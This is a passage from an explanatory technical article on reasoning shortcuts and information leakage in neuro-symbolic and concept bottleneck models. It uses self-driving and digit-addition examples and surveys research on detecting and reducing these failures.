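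Shortcuts cause problems when the rule changes. For example, the ambulance mentioned earlier may drive through red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The table compares a correct concept extractor with three shortcuts.

| On the road | Ordinary rule, all four extractors | Emergency rule, correct extractor | "Red light" fires for both | Names swapped | "Pedestrian" fires for both |
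| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Go | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Stop | Go | Go | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go | Go | Stop |
| Red light and pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go | Stop | Stop |

Under the ordinary rule, all four extractors lead to the same decisions, so testing those decisions can't distinguish them, however many images are used. Under the emergency rule, two of the shortcuts send the ambulance towards a pedestrian. The shortcut where "pedestrian" fires for both pedestrians and red lights is safe but useless, since the ambulance would wait at every red light.

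Shortcuts also undermine other uses of the concepts. If the car stops for a pedestrian and its explanation is "red light", the explanation is false. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is 1, but the proof, though valid, would be useless if "pedestrian" is never 1. Further training can spread the error. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car whose "red light" concept is already wrong later learns a rule about stop signs and comes to treat them as red lights.

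They also point out that shortcuts do no harm if people only want accurate decisions that obey the rules, but most of the safety case for a symbolic bottleneck depends on people reading, correcting or reusing the concepts.

Some shortcuts are much cruder. Marra and colleagues describe a model that is given three images of digits and learns only from the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by classifying every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls trivial solutions like this constraint satisfaction shortcuts, and warns that they are a particular problem when rules provide most of the training signal.

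### Counting the possible readings

Digit addition lets us count shortcuts exactly. Suppose a network must learn to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with no digit labels. It reads each image separately and reads every 4 the same way.

The network's readings of "4" and "5" must add up to 9, which is possible in ten ways, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. Its readings of "3" and "2" must add up to 5, which is possible in six ways. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 possible readings of the four digits, and only one is right. For example, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and get both sums right.

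Adding the example 4 + 4 = 8 forces the network to read 4 correctly, and therefore 5 as well, which leaves 6 readings. Also adding 3 + 3 = 6 leaves only 1. Adding a thousand more pictures of 4 + 5 instead would still leave all 60, so the choice of examples matters more than their number.

The general version uses a function called a concept remapping. Let g be the true concept values in an input and β(g) the answer that the rules give for them. A remapping α replaces g with the values the model uses instead. It is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one g, but

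β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is therefore

Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

where the sum covers every remapping the network could learn. The term in brackets is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the −1 removes the correct grounding.

For the dashcam model, three combinations lead to "stop": a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, or both. A flexible enough network could replace each of them with any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that always produce the right decision. One is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts, even if the training set contains every combination. In general, M combinations that lead to the same answer multiply the number of these remappings by M^M. If the car must also stop for obstacles, seven combinations lead to "stop", and there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

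The formula also shows the four causes of shortcuts:

- The rules may give the same answer for different concepts. If the training labels distinguished stopping for a light, for a person and for both, each answer would fit only one combination, and there would be no shortcuts.
- The data may lack some combinations. If no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the model can treat that scene in any of four ways instead of three, and the 27 remappings become 36.
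- The loss, which is the error that training minimises, usually covers only the final answer. A model pays no penalty for concepts that are wrong but lead to the right answer.
- The model class may be too flexible. Suppose a model has to say whether two handwritten bits differ. If one network reads both images together, there are 15 shortcuts. If it reads each image separately, there is only one, which is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

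The choice among the main neuro-symbolic methods makes little difference here, because any method that applies the rules correctly to definite concept values has the same shortcuts of this kind.

### When only the right concepts fit

Researchers call concepts identifiable if the training data and rules leave only one possible grounding. The count above doesn't fully establish identifiability, because it covers only remappings that replace each combination with one definite alternative. A model could also split its probability between concepts. For example, it could treat every pedestrian as "red light" with probability 0.5 and "pedestrian" with probability 0.5, and it would still be certain to stop.

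Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that a count of zero rules out hedged shortcuts too, under conditions that Marconato and colleagues set out:

1. The true concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the answer.
2. Each input determines its concept values.
3. The rules give exactly one answer for each combination of concepts.
4. If the model divides its probability between two combinations that lead to different answers, it is less sure of its answer than if it had chosen one of them.

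When these conditions hold, any model that fits the training answers as well as possible, given unlimited data, must have the right concepts on that kind of data. Probabilistic logic and the semantic loss meet the fourth condition, but only some kinds of fuzzy logic do. The second condition is harder to meet on a real road, because fog or a parked lorry can hide a pedestrian.

Yang and colleagues showed in 2024 that if even one answer in the training data fits more than one combination of concepts, and the network is flexible enough, the model can get every answer right while its error on the concepts is arbitrarily large. This is practically unavoidable for a car with many concepts and only "stop" and "go" as labels.

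Restricting the network can help a lot. Wang and colleagues found a simple test for shortcuts in models that use one reader for every image, as in digit addition. A rule passes if giving it the same value twice produces a different answer for each value. Addition passes, since 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2, and so on up to 18. A shared digit reader therefore has no shortcuts if the training data include all the pairs, which helps to explain why the DeepProbLog demonstration worked. Checking whether two bits are equal fails the test, since the answer is "equal" for both 0 and 0 and 1 and 1.

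When a rule passes the test, the concept error for inputs of k images shrinks at least in proportion to

(error on the answers)^(1/k)

For pairs, this is a square root, so cutting the error on sums by a factor of 100 guarantees only about a tenfold cut in the error on digits. The guarantee weakens as inputs get longer.

For other tasks, an engineer might look for two concept values that could be swapped without changing any answer. This would catch the confusion between red lights and pedestrians. But Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) showed in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that a task can have shortcuts even if no such swap exists.

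Suppose a model learns to recognise the hand shapes in rock-paper-scissors only from who won. If it swapped any two shapes, it would get some winners wrong. But it could read rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, and get every winner right. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) explains that shortcuts are the same failure if they differ only by such a relabelling, which preserves the rules. Finding these symmetries therefore lets researchers treat those shortcuts as one in training and evaluation.

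Takemura and colleagues also proved that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a task has no shortcuts, #P-complete to count them, and NP-hard to find the smallest repair, so no known algorithm does any of these efficiently for every set of rules. Their checker can still certify that particular sets of rules allow only the intended reading, which may be enough for a short list of traffic rules.

### Finding shortcuts in practice

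The main test suite is rsbench, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024. It lets researchers compare models and remedies on the same tasks, which range from arithmetic to driving. It also includes a tool called countrss that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a model. The tool represents each remapping as a table of 0s and 1s that shows which learned value stands for which true one. It then writes the conditions for a shortcut as a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to count the solutions. This method relies on the assumption that the network processes each object separately, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

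A high count is a warning about the task, but a particular model may still have learned the right concepts. The direct way to find out is to compare its concepts with human labels on a test set. One of the measures in rsbench, called collapse, shows whether a model merges different concepts:

collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of true combinations, and p is the number of different combinations the model predicts. If "red light" fires for both red lights and pedestrians, the dashcam model predicts only two of the four combinations, and its collapse is 0.5. If the names are swapped, it predicts all four and its collapse is 0, but it would still drive an ambulance at pedestrians. Collapse is therefore useful only alongside accuracy on the individual concepts.

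Developers can check concepts without any labels by training several models on the same task and comparing the concepts they learn. If the models are equally accurate but apply "pedestrian" to different things, the task is ambiguous. Matching concepts are weaker evidence, since the models may all have learned the same shortcut.

Nobody knows how common shortcuts are in real applications. Marconato and colleagues cite many cases in research, including some in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In one task, the agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. It can swap the names "pickaxe" and "gem" without losing reward, because it needs both. Umili and colleagues found an extremely large number of possible shortcuts in tasks of this type. The swaps didn't make the agents worse at the original task, but they could cause failures when an agent reused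 its concepts in a new one.

### Shortcuts with a learned reasoning layer

So far, we have assumed that the rules are fixed and correct. In a concept bottleneck model, the reasoning layer is usually learned too, so errors in the concepts and the reasoning can cancel out and leave the predictions correct. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) called these cases joint reasoning shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has to output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose the training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could read all even digits as 0 and all odd digits as 1, and then learn to subtract instead of add:

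| Pair | Right answer | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even, even | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Odd, odd | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Odd, even | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Even, odd (not in training) | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The model makes no errors on its training data but gives an impossible answer on the missing pair. If the rule had been fixed as addition, the same misreading of the digits would have given the right answer, because 0 + 1 is odd.

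Some joint shortcuts are harmless. If a model calls every red light "concept 7" and its reasoning layer treats concept 7 correctly, someone can rename the concept. But there can be far more joint shortcuts than ordinary ones, and remedies that work with fixed rules are often less effective when the model also learns the rules. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate without ensuring that the model learns the right rule. This is a good reason to write safety rules by hand where possible, although the concepts still need checking.

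### Remedies and their costs

The example with 60 readings gives a rough idea of how much each remedy helps. The table shows how many readings remain if training includes the two sums and one of these remedies.

| Added to the two sums | Readings left |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 |
| Reconstructing the images from the digits | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| A label for one image of a 4 | 6 |
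| The product of the digits | 4 |
| The product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| Labels for one image of a 4 and one of a 3 | 1 |

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, and a few well-chosen labels can help a lot. But in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and still be wrong about the others. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Networks that process each object separately need fewer labels, since what they learn about a pedestrian in one scene carries over to the next.

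Training on several tasks at once also narrows the possible readings, since one set of concepts has to work for all of them. The tasks need to complement each other. Marconato and colleagues suggest combining the sum with the product. In this example, that leaves four readings, not just the intended one as they say, because swapping 4 with 5 or 3 with 2 changes neither the sum nor the product. Adding a task that asks which digit is larger settles the order. For driving, training on the ordinary and emergency rules together would separate pedestrians from red lights, but someone would have to collect correct decisions for emergencies.

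Engineers can sometimes add a rule instead of a task. For example, a rule that a light can't be red and green at once should make it harder for a model to report a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green. But a flexible network could still do this if it also stopped reporting green lights whenever it detected a pedestrian. In digit addition, engineers can't add a rule without changing what addition means.

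Reconstruction trains a second network to redraw the input from the concepts. If the model reads both 4 and 2 as a 4, the concepts don't show which digit to draw, so training discourages that reading. This excludes the 24 readings that give two different digits the same value, but not the 36 that give each digit a distinct value, right or wrong. Reconstruction also requires concepts that correspond to clearly separate parts of the picture. A street can't be redrawn from "red light" and "pedestrian" without a lot of other information. Contrastive learning, a related method, avoids redrawing. It trains the model to assign the same concepts to two altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce shortcuts.

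Entropy maximisation takes even less effort. It rewards high entropy in the model's average predictions, which encourages the model to use all the concept values about equally often across many inputs. A model that reads everything as 0 has an entropy of zero, so this discourages the crudest shortcuts. But entropy maximisation can't distinguish correct digits from shuffled ones, and no formal result shows that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

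If a model has learned the right concepts but mixed up their names, developers can use a few labelled examples to rename them afterwards. This would fix the dashcam model with swapped names, but not the one whose "red light" concept fires for both, because renaming a concept doesn't split it in two.

Even the stronger remedies have worked better on simple images than on images of real roads. According to Marconato and colleagues, concept labels prevented all shortcuts in tests with digits, geometric patterns and computer-generated shapes, but not on BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes. Prototypes, entropy maximisation and the inferred labels of abductive learning also left some shortcuts there. Nobody had evaluated the other main remedies on that dataset. This is probably the most worrying result in the area for a carmaker, because driving scenes are much closer to the carmaker's problem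 than handwritten digits are.

Some shortcuts are more dangerous than others. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights is more dangerous than one that confuses two kinds of obstacle it must always avoid, which may not matter at all. Developers with a limited labelling budget should start with the distinctions where an error could hurt someone.

### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes need only one or a few labelled examples of each concept. The network turns these examples into vectors, averages each concept's vectors to get its prototype, and classifies a new image by how close it is to each prototype. If the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example of each can, in theory, reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labels do.

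Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, combined this idea with a search through the answers that the rules allow. Let z be the vector of a new image and z_c the prototype of concept c. The probability of c is

p(c) = exp(−‖z − z_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − z_k‖²)

where the sum covers all the prototypes. If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "3", 3 from the one for "8", and very large from all the others, it is a 3 with probability 0.88 and an 8 with probability 0.12.

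The method, Soft-PNet, then trains the network roughly as follows:

1. It prepares a store of concept combinations that obey the rules. For two digits that add up to 10, these are the nine pairs from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1.
2. For each training example, it selects several combinations that fit the known answer.
3. It scores them by how well the images match the prototypes, and makes small random changes to look for better ones.
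4. It gives the best-scoring combinations the most weight and trains the network to predict the resulting mixture.

Earlier soft grounding methods also searched the permitted combinations, but scored them with the network's own predictions. At the start of training, those predictions are little better than guesses, so the search could settle on a shortcut and reinforce it.

The researchers tested both approaches, giving Soft-PNet one labelled image per digit, and averaged the results over ten runs. In one task, the models trained on sums of two even or two odd digits, then had to add an even digit and an odd one. In the other, they judged whether 4-by-4 Sudoku grids of handwritten digits were valid.

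| Task | Digits read correctly, earlier method | Digits read correctly, Soft-PNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sums of digits | 27% | 96% |
| Sudoku | 32% | 99% |

These are very large improvements for ten or fewer labels. An earlier prototype method was about as accurate but needed a new hand-designed loss for each task, and Soft-PNet cut the training time per pass through the data by up to half. However, handwritten digits form neat clusters, and pedestrians vary more. One example is unlikely to capture children, cyclists pushing their bikes and people half hidden by a van.

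### Showing which concepts are ambiguous

Developers who can't remove every shortcut can still build a model that is uncertain about the affected concepts. Ordinary neuro-symbolic models tend to be very confident even when their concepts are wrong. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) states that a model should ideally give equal probability to combinations of concepts that the training data can't distinguish.

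BEARS (Marconato et al., 2024) approximates this by training an ensemble of concept extractors, usually five to ten. An extra term in the loss pushes them towards different groundings that all give the right answers. The average of their predictions is uncertain wherever they disagree.

Suppose one extractor's "red light" fires for both red lights and pedestrians, and another's "pedestrian" does. When someone crosses at a green light, the extractors output:

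| | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | "Green light" | Stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First extractor | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Second extractor | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

The ensemble is confident about the green light and about stopping, but completely uncertain whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian. An engineer using it in an ambulance could therefore require the vehicle to stop whenever the probability of "pedestrian" is above 0.1. In experiments, BEARS helped models identify their ambiguous concepts considerably better than other standard methods of estimating uncertainty did.

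A single extractor usually can't do the same, because most of them treat concepts as independent. If it outputs 0.5 for "red light" and 0.5 for "pedestrian", the formula for independent concepts gives

P(stop) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Many developers assume that concepts are independent to speed up the calculation, but this assumption has a serious drawback. The extractor cannot express "one or the other, but certainly not neither". Its decision gets worse when it expresses uncertainty, so training pushes it to commit to one grounding. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, proved that models with independent concepts can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts.

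NeSyDM, a newer method, uses one model instead of an ensemble. It starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones. For example, after setting "red light" to 0, it can set "pedestrian" to 1. Within each step it still treats the concepts as independent, which lets it reuse existing fast methods. In tests, its uncertainty estimates and its concept accuracy on unfamiliar inputs matched or beat those of BEARS.

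These estimates also show where labels would help most. In active learning, people label the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. Using BEARS to choose those concepts resolved shortcuts with fewer labels than the usual approach, because an ordinary model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether its concepts are right.

But these methods can detect an ambiguity only if they find more than one grounding. If every extractor in an ensemble learns the same shortcut, their average will be confident even though the concepts are wrong.

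### Shortcuts in foundation models

Foundation models may avoid many of these problems because developers train them on very large and varied datasets. A model trained to match huge numbers of pictures with captions has in effect trained on many tasks, with the words "pedestrian" and "red light" appearing in many different contexts. Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that such models provide high-quality concepts in some domains. A current vision-language model would be unlikely to confuse a pedestrian with a traffic light. It is more realistic to worry about the less common concepts that specialists need, and that further training on final answers alone might shift what a concept variable responds to.

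Stein and colleagues reported a related failure in 2025. When models are asked to solve a task by writing both the concepts and a program, they sometimes invent poorly grounded symbols and still get accurate results. The researchers called these symbol hallucinations. Symbol hallucinations resemble reasoning shortcuts, but they don't come from ambiguity in a fixed set of rules, so the existing theory of shortcuts doesn't directly cover them.

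Language models can also skip steps that a question was meant to require. One example is the question "In which city of the Orange Free State was the author of ..." A model should identify Tolkien and then his birthplace, but it could answer "Bloemfontein" just because the question mentions the Orange Free State. Jiang and Bansal found in 2019 that models trained on some question-answering datasets often took this kind of shortcut.

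*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports tests of three recent vision-language models with all the images removed. Some of their scores held up, often because a model kept giving the same answer and that answer happened to be common. This is an ordinary shortcut, based on a pattern in the answers rather than on misused concepts. Removing the images detects it easily, but wouldn't catch a model that uses the image and labels every pedestrian a red light.

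Nobody has yet established whether foundation models learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the theory assumes a separate concept extractor and reasoning layer. But if a developer uses a foundation model as the extractor in front of fixed rules, the same checks apply as for any other extractor. The most informative checks use scenes that show one concept without the other, such as a pedestrian at a green light or a red light on an empty road, and compare the extractor's output for each concept with a human label.

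## Checking that nothing gets around the concepts

A concept extractor can agree with human labels on every test image and still have leakage, which means that a concept variable carries information beyond what its name describes and the reasoning layer uses it. In a reasoning shortcut, the "pedestrian" variable responds to something other than pedestrians, so enough labelled images will expose the error. But a "pedestrian" variable with leakage can match every label, because the labels are only yes or no and the extra information is in the variable's exact score.

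### A toy case

Suppose a car has one concept, "pedestrian", and every image in its small training set shows a pedestrian. Half of these people are in the road, where the car should stop, and half are on the pavement, where it should go. The true concept value is 1 in every image, so it can't help with the decision. But suppose the extractor outputs 0.93 when the person is in the road and 0.91 when the person is on the pavement. Both scores mean "yes", and a learned reasoning layer can use the difference:

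P(stop) = σ(1000 × (p − 0.92))

For 0.93 this gives σ(10), or 0.99995, and for 0.91 it gives σ(−10), or 0.00005. The car gets every decision right, and its concept accuracy is 100%. But someone reading the concepts would see "pedestrian: yes" both times and could not tell why the car stopped the first time and drove on the second.

Rounding turns both scores into 1, so the reasoning layer gets the same input for every image and can be right only half the time. Leakage also spoils corrections. If an engineer confirms that there is a pedestrian by setting the concept to 1, the car stops even for people on the pavement, because 1 is above 0.92.

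*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the soft scores ĉ add about the answer y for someone who already knows the yes-or-no values c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the toy case, leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and after rounding it is 0. This measure also counts legitimate uncertainty as leakage. A score of 0.6 instead of 0.99 may only reflect fog, which a driver would want to know about.

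Leakage is mainly a problem for learned reasoning layers, since a fixed formula hardly reacts to such small differences.

### Early evidence

Researchers demonstrated leakage within a year of the first concept bottleneck models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one of the ten clinical signs as a concept. A predictor given the sign's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the sign. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a model with all ten concepts. A variable named after a single sign therefore carried most of the information needed to predict the grade. Independently trained models did about as well as the predictor given the true value.

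Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, to see where the concept predictors get their information. For "leg colour", the maps did not highlight the bird's leg, and for "wing pattern", they highlighted the whole bird. Independent training didn't fix this. This evidence is weaker than the X-ray result because the researchers suspected that saliency maps may not suit these models. The extractor may also have inferred leg colour from the rest of the bird, since all birds of a species share the same cleaned labels.

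Leakage can happen even without joint training, which seemed at first to be its source because it rewards an extractor for helping with the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concepts were always "no" and allowed only a 50% guess. They trained the extractor on the concepts alone, then trained a second network on the extractor's scores. The second network was right 69% of the time.

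This works because a score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. The "4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone could predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

The concepts don't even have to mean anything. In another test, the researchers drew random boundaries through the space of images and used the side of each boundary an image fell on as a concept. The table shows how often a network could then tell odd digits from even ones.

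| Random concepts | From the true yes-or-no values | From the soft scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels directly reached 99%. With enough soft concepts, most of the image gets through.

In the experiment most relevant to safety, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts but labelled only two. The right answer was "yes" if at least two of the three were true. The labelled concepts settle the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise the third decides. Knowing only those two concepts allows at most 75% accuracy, but jointly trained models exceeded 90%. Their two named variables also carried information about the third concept. When a spare, unlabelled variable was added, it did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the named variables kept leaking information.

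### Measuring leakage in a trained model

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores that compare the model's concept values with the true ones. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a learned concept carries about the answer. For concept i it is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ_i is the learned value and c_i the true one. In the toy case, the true concept says nothing about the answer and the learned score determines it, so CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

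Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two learned concepts carry about each other:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

ICL is above zero if the "pedestrian" score rises slightly whenever the light is red, even though pedestrians are equally common at red and green lights. For a whole model, the researchers average each score over the concepts or pairs of concepts.

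Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated 3D shapes, and both got 100% of the concepts and answers right. They then replaced every concept value with the true one, which should not reduce accuracy. One model stayed as accurate as the true concepts allow. The other fell 67 percentage points below that level, because its reasoning layer depended on details of the concept scores that the replacement had erased. This second model also had clearly higher leakage scores than the first.

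Across eight datasets, the correlation between this drop and CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. The weakest results were on photographs of skin lesions, where a correlation of 0.49 means CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the drop between models. So the scores are useful for comparing designs, but developers should still test corrections directly.

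The researchers also varied the design to see what causes leakage. Giving the concept labels too little weight in joint training increased it. Raising the weight reduced leakage until it levelled off above zero, and very high weights sometimes made the model fail at its task. Logits leaked more than probabilities because they can carry more extra information. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

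The remaining cause of leakage is a reasoning layer that is too simple. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express that, so joint training trains the extractor to compute part of the answer and pass it on in the scores. Leakage was higher with the simpler layer in seven of nine comparisons. Developers often choose a weighted sum to make the model easier to read, but that choice can increase leakage.

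Concept embeddings replace each score with a vector, and their design makes them leak. Training requires only that the concept can be read from the vector, which has plenty of room for other information. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that embedding models identified birds about as well with up to 90% of their concepts removed. They also found in their own tests that stronger concept supervision made the vectors carry more information about other concepts, whereas it has the opposite effect on single scores.

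Embedding models can also do well for a bad reason when people correct them. Developers often train them with random corrections, which select the "present" or "absent" vector according to the truth. This can make whichever vector matches the truth more informative about the answer than the other. Correcting "pedestrian" would then improve the decision partly by letting through more unnamed information. The researchers call this effect alignment leakage and found it on two of their five datasets.

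A model can get a low CTL or ICL score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for embeddings and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scores lowest because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. CTL and ICL are computed from the concept values, so they can't detect information that bypasses the concepts.

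### Why standard training permits it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. Minimising the concept error pushes each variable to contain everything about its concept, but doesn't stop it from containing other information too. In the worst case, a variable could encode the entire image and still have no concept error, as long as the concept could be predicted from the variable.

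To test this, they left some known properties off the concept list and measured how much the concept layer revealed about them beyond what the true concepts explain. In one dataset, the task was to identify an object's shape, and one omitted property was its horizontal position. The internal layer of an ordinary network removed 35% of the uncertainty about that position, while a standard bottleneck removed 28% and embeddings removed 43%. The layers also retained some information about vertical position, which didn't help with the task. On bird photographs, all three removed only about 4% of the uncertainty.

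### Residual channels

Some designers let information bypass the concepts on purpose, usually because the concept vocabulary is incomplete. They add a residual channel, which passes unnamed information to the reasoning layer. The decision becomes f(ĉ, r), where r is a list of numbers computed from the input without any labels. With this channel, a car could learn to stop for a fallen tree even if nobody had included "obstacle" among the concepts.

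Leakage can make a model much more accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports on bird classifiers trained with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts almost as accurately as the model without leakage.

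The danger is that the reasoning layer may rely on the residual channel so much that the named concepts become decoration. To see how much it could rely on it, developers can split the information about the answer into two parts:

I(y; c, r) = I(y; c) + I(y; r | c)

In the earlier fallen-tree example, the car needs 0.81 bits of information, and its two concepts provide 0.31. If the residual channel provides the other 0.5, it carries about 62% of the information.

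But a reasoning layer may not use all the information it receives, so developers should also test what it uses. They can keep an image's concepts, swap in the residual values from a different image, and count how many decisions change. If the reasoning layer is a weighted sum, they can also read each part's contribution directly. If the concepts add 1.5 in favour of stopping and the residual channel adds 4 in favour of going, the car goes even though the display still shows "pedestrian". For safety, one such case matters more than a low average contribution from the residual channel.

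Espinosa Zarlenga compared the models' weights instead. On average, the hybrid and the model without leakage shared about 4.3 of their five most important inputs for each species. Two versions of the model without leakage that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5. This is a good sign, but the comparison covers only the five largest weights, and hundreds of small ones can add up to more than those five.

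Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose penalizing a model during training for relying on the side channel. This would let developers choose how much accuracy to gain from unnamed information, instead of finding out after training.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for leakage is to use hard concepts, whose scores are rounded. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with soft scores, which could only be due to leakage, and fell to about 50% with rounded scores, as expected from uninformative concepts. Where the concepts were relevant but ambiguous, adding an estimate of the extractor's uncertainty recovered some accuracy.

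Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but a long list of concepts can still carry a lot of information. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that irrelevant hard concepts can pass on unintended information, and the 78% accuracy from 100 random yes-or-no values illustrates this. Each of those values was correct, so the problem was the choice of concepts. Developers can reduce this risk by removing concepts that should not affect the decision.

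In independent training, the reasoning layer is trained only on true values, so it never learns what the difference between 0.91 and 0.93 means. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that combining independent training with hard concepts reduces performance, because the two parts can't adapt to each other. The loss can be severe if the vocabulary is incomplete. The 47.6% bird model was trained independently.

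Modelling the dependence between concepts recovers some of that accuracy legitimately. A bird with webbed feet is more likely to have a flat beak, so a model that has learned this can correct a poor reading of the beak. Autoregressive models predict the hard concepts one after another, each using the earlier ones, while stochastic models learn a joint distribution over all of them, which is faster. Linking the concepts did not appear to open a new route for leakage when *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a model of this general kind by shuffling the concept values so that they no longer matched the images. But a label-free model with continuous scores leaked strongly.

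Another approach divides the decision into a tree of smaller ones. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if each of m branching points uses its own concepts, preserving the full information takes about m times as many random concepts as in a single flat layer.

Information penalties attack the problem in the scores themselves. Almudévar and colleagues add a term to the training error that, for yes-or-no concepts, amounts to

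γ Σ (z_j − t_j)²

Here z_j is the score for concept j, and the target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so every image with a pedestrian should get the same pedestrian score. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. As logits, 0.91 and 0.93 are about 2.31 and 2.59, so the noise would mostly hide the difference. A larger γ makes the bottleneck stricter.

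The table shows how often models with each remedy gave the right answer in their tests.

| Model | Object shapes | Everyday photos (CIFAR-10) | Birds (CUB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard bottleneck | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard concepts, autoregressive | 24.2% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| Hard concepts, stochastic | 24.2% | 62.3% | 73.5% |
| Weak information penalty | 92.7% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| Strong information penalty | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

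The remedies sharply reduced accuracy on the object shapes because the concepts in that task carry little information about shape. About three quarters of the standard model's answers there had been right only because of information outside its concepts. On the birds, where the concepts are informative, even the strictest remedies lowered task accuracy by only about four percentage points. Concept accuracy hardly changed.

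The penalty was much less effective on ordinary photographs. With the object shapes, a strong penalty removed all measurable information about the omitted properties. With the CIFAR-10 photographs, knowing the layer's output still reduced uncertainty about those properties by 17.6%, compared with 18.5% for the standard model. A carmaker using this method would need to measure how much of this information remained, and would probably do better to round the scores as well.

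### Whether leakage matters if the answers are right

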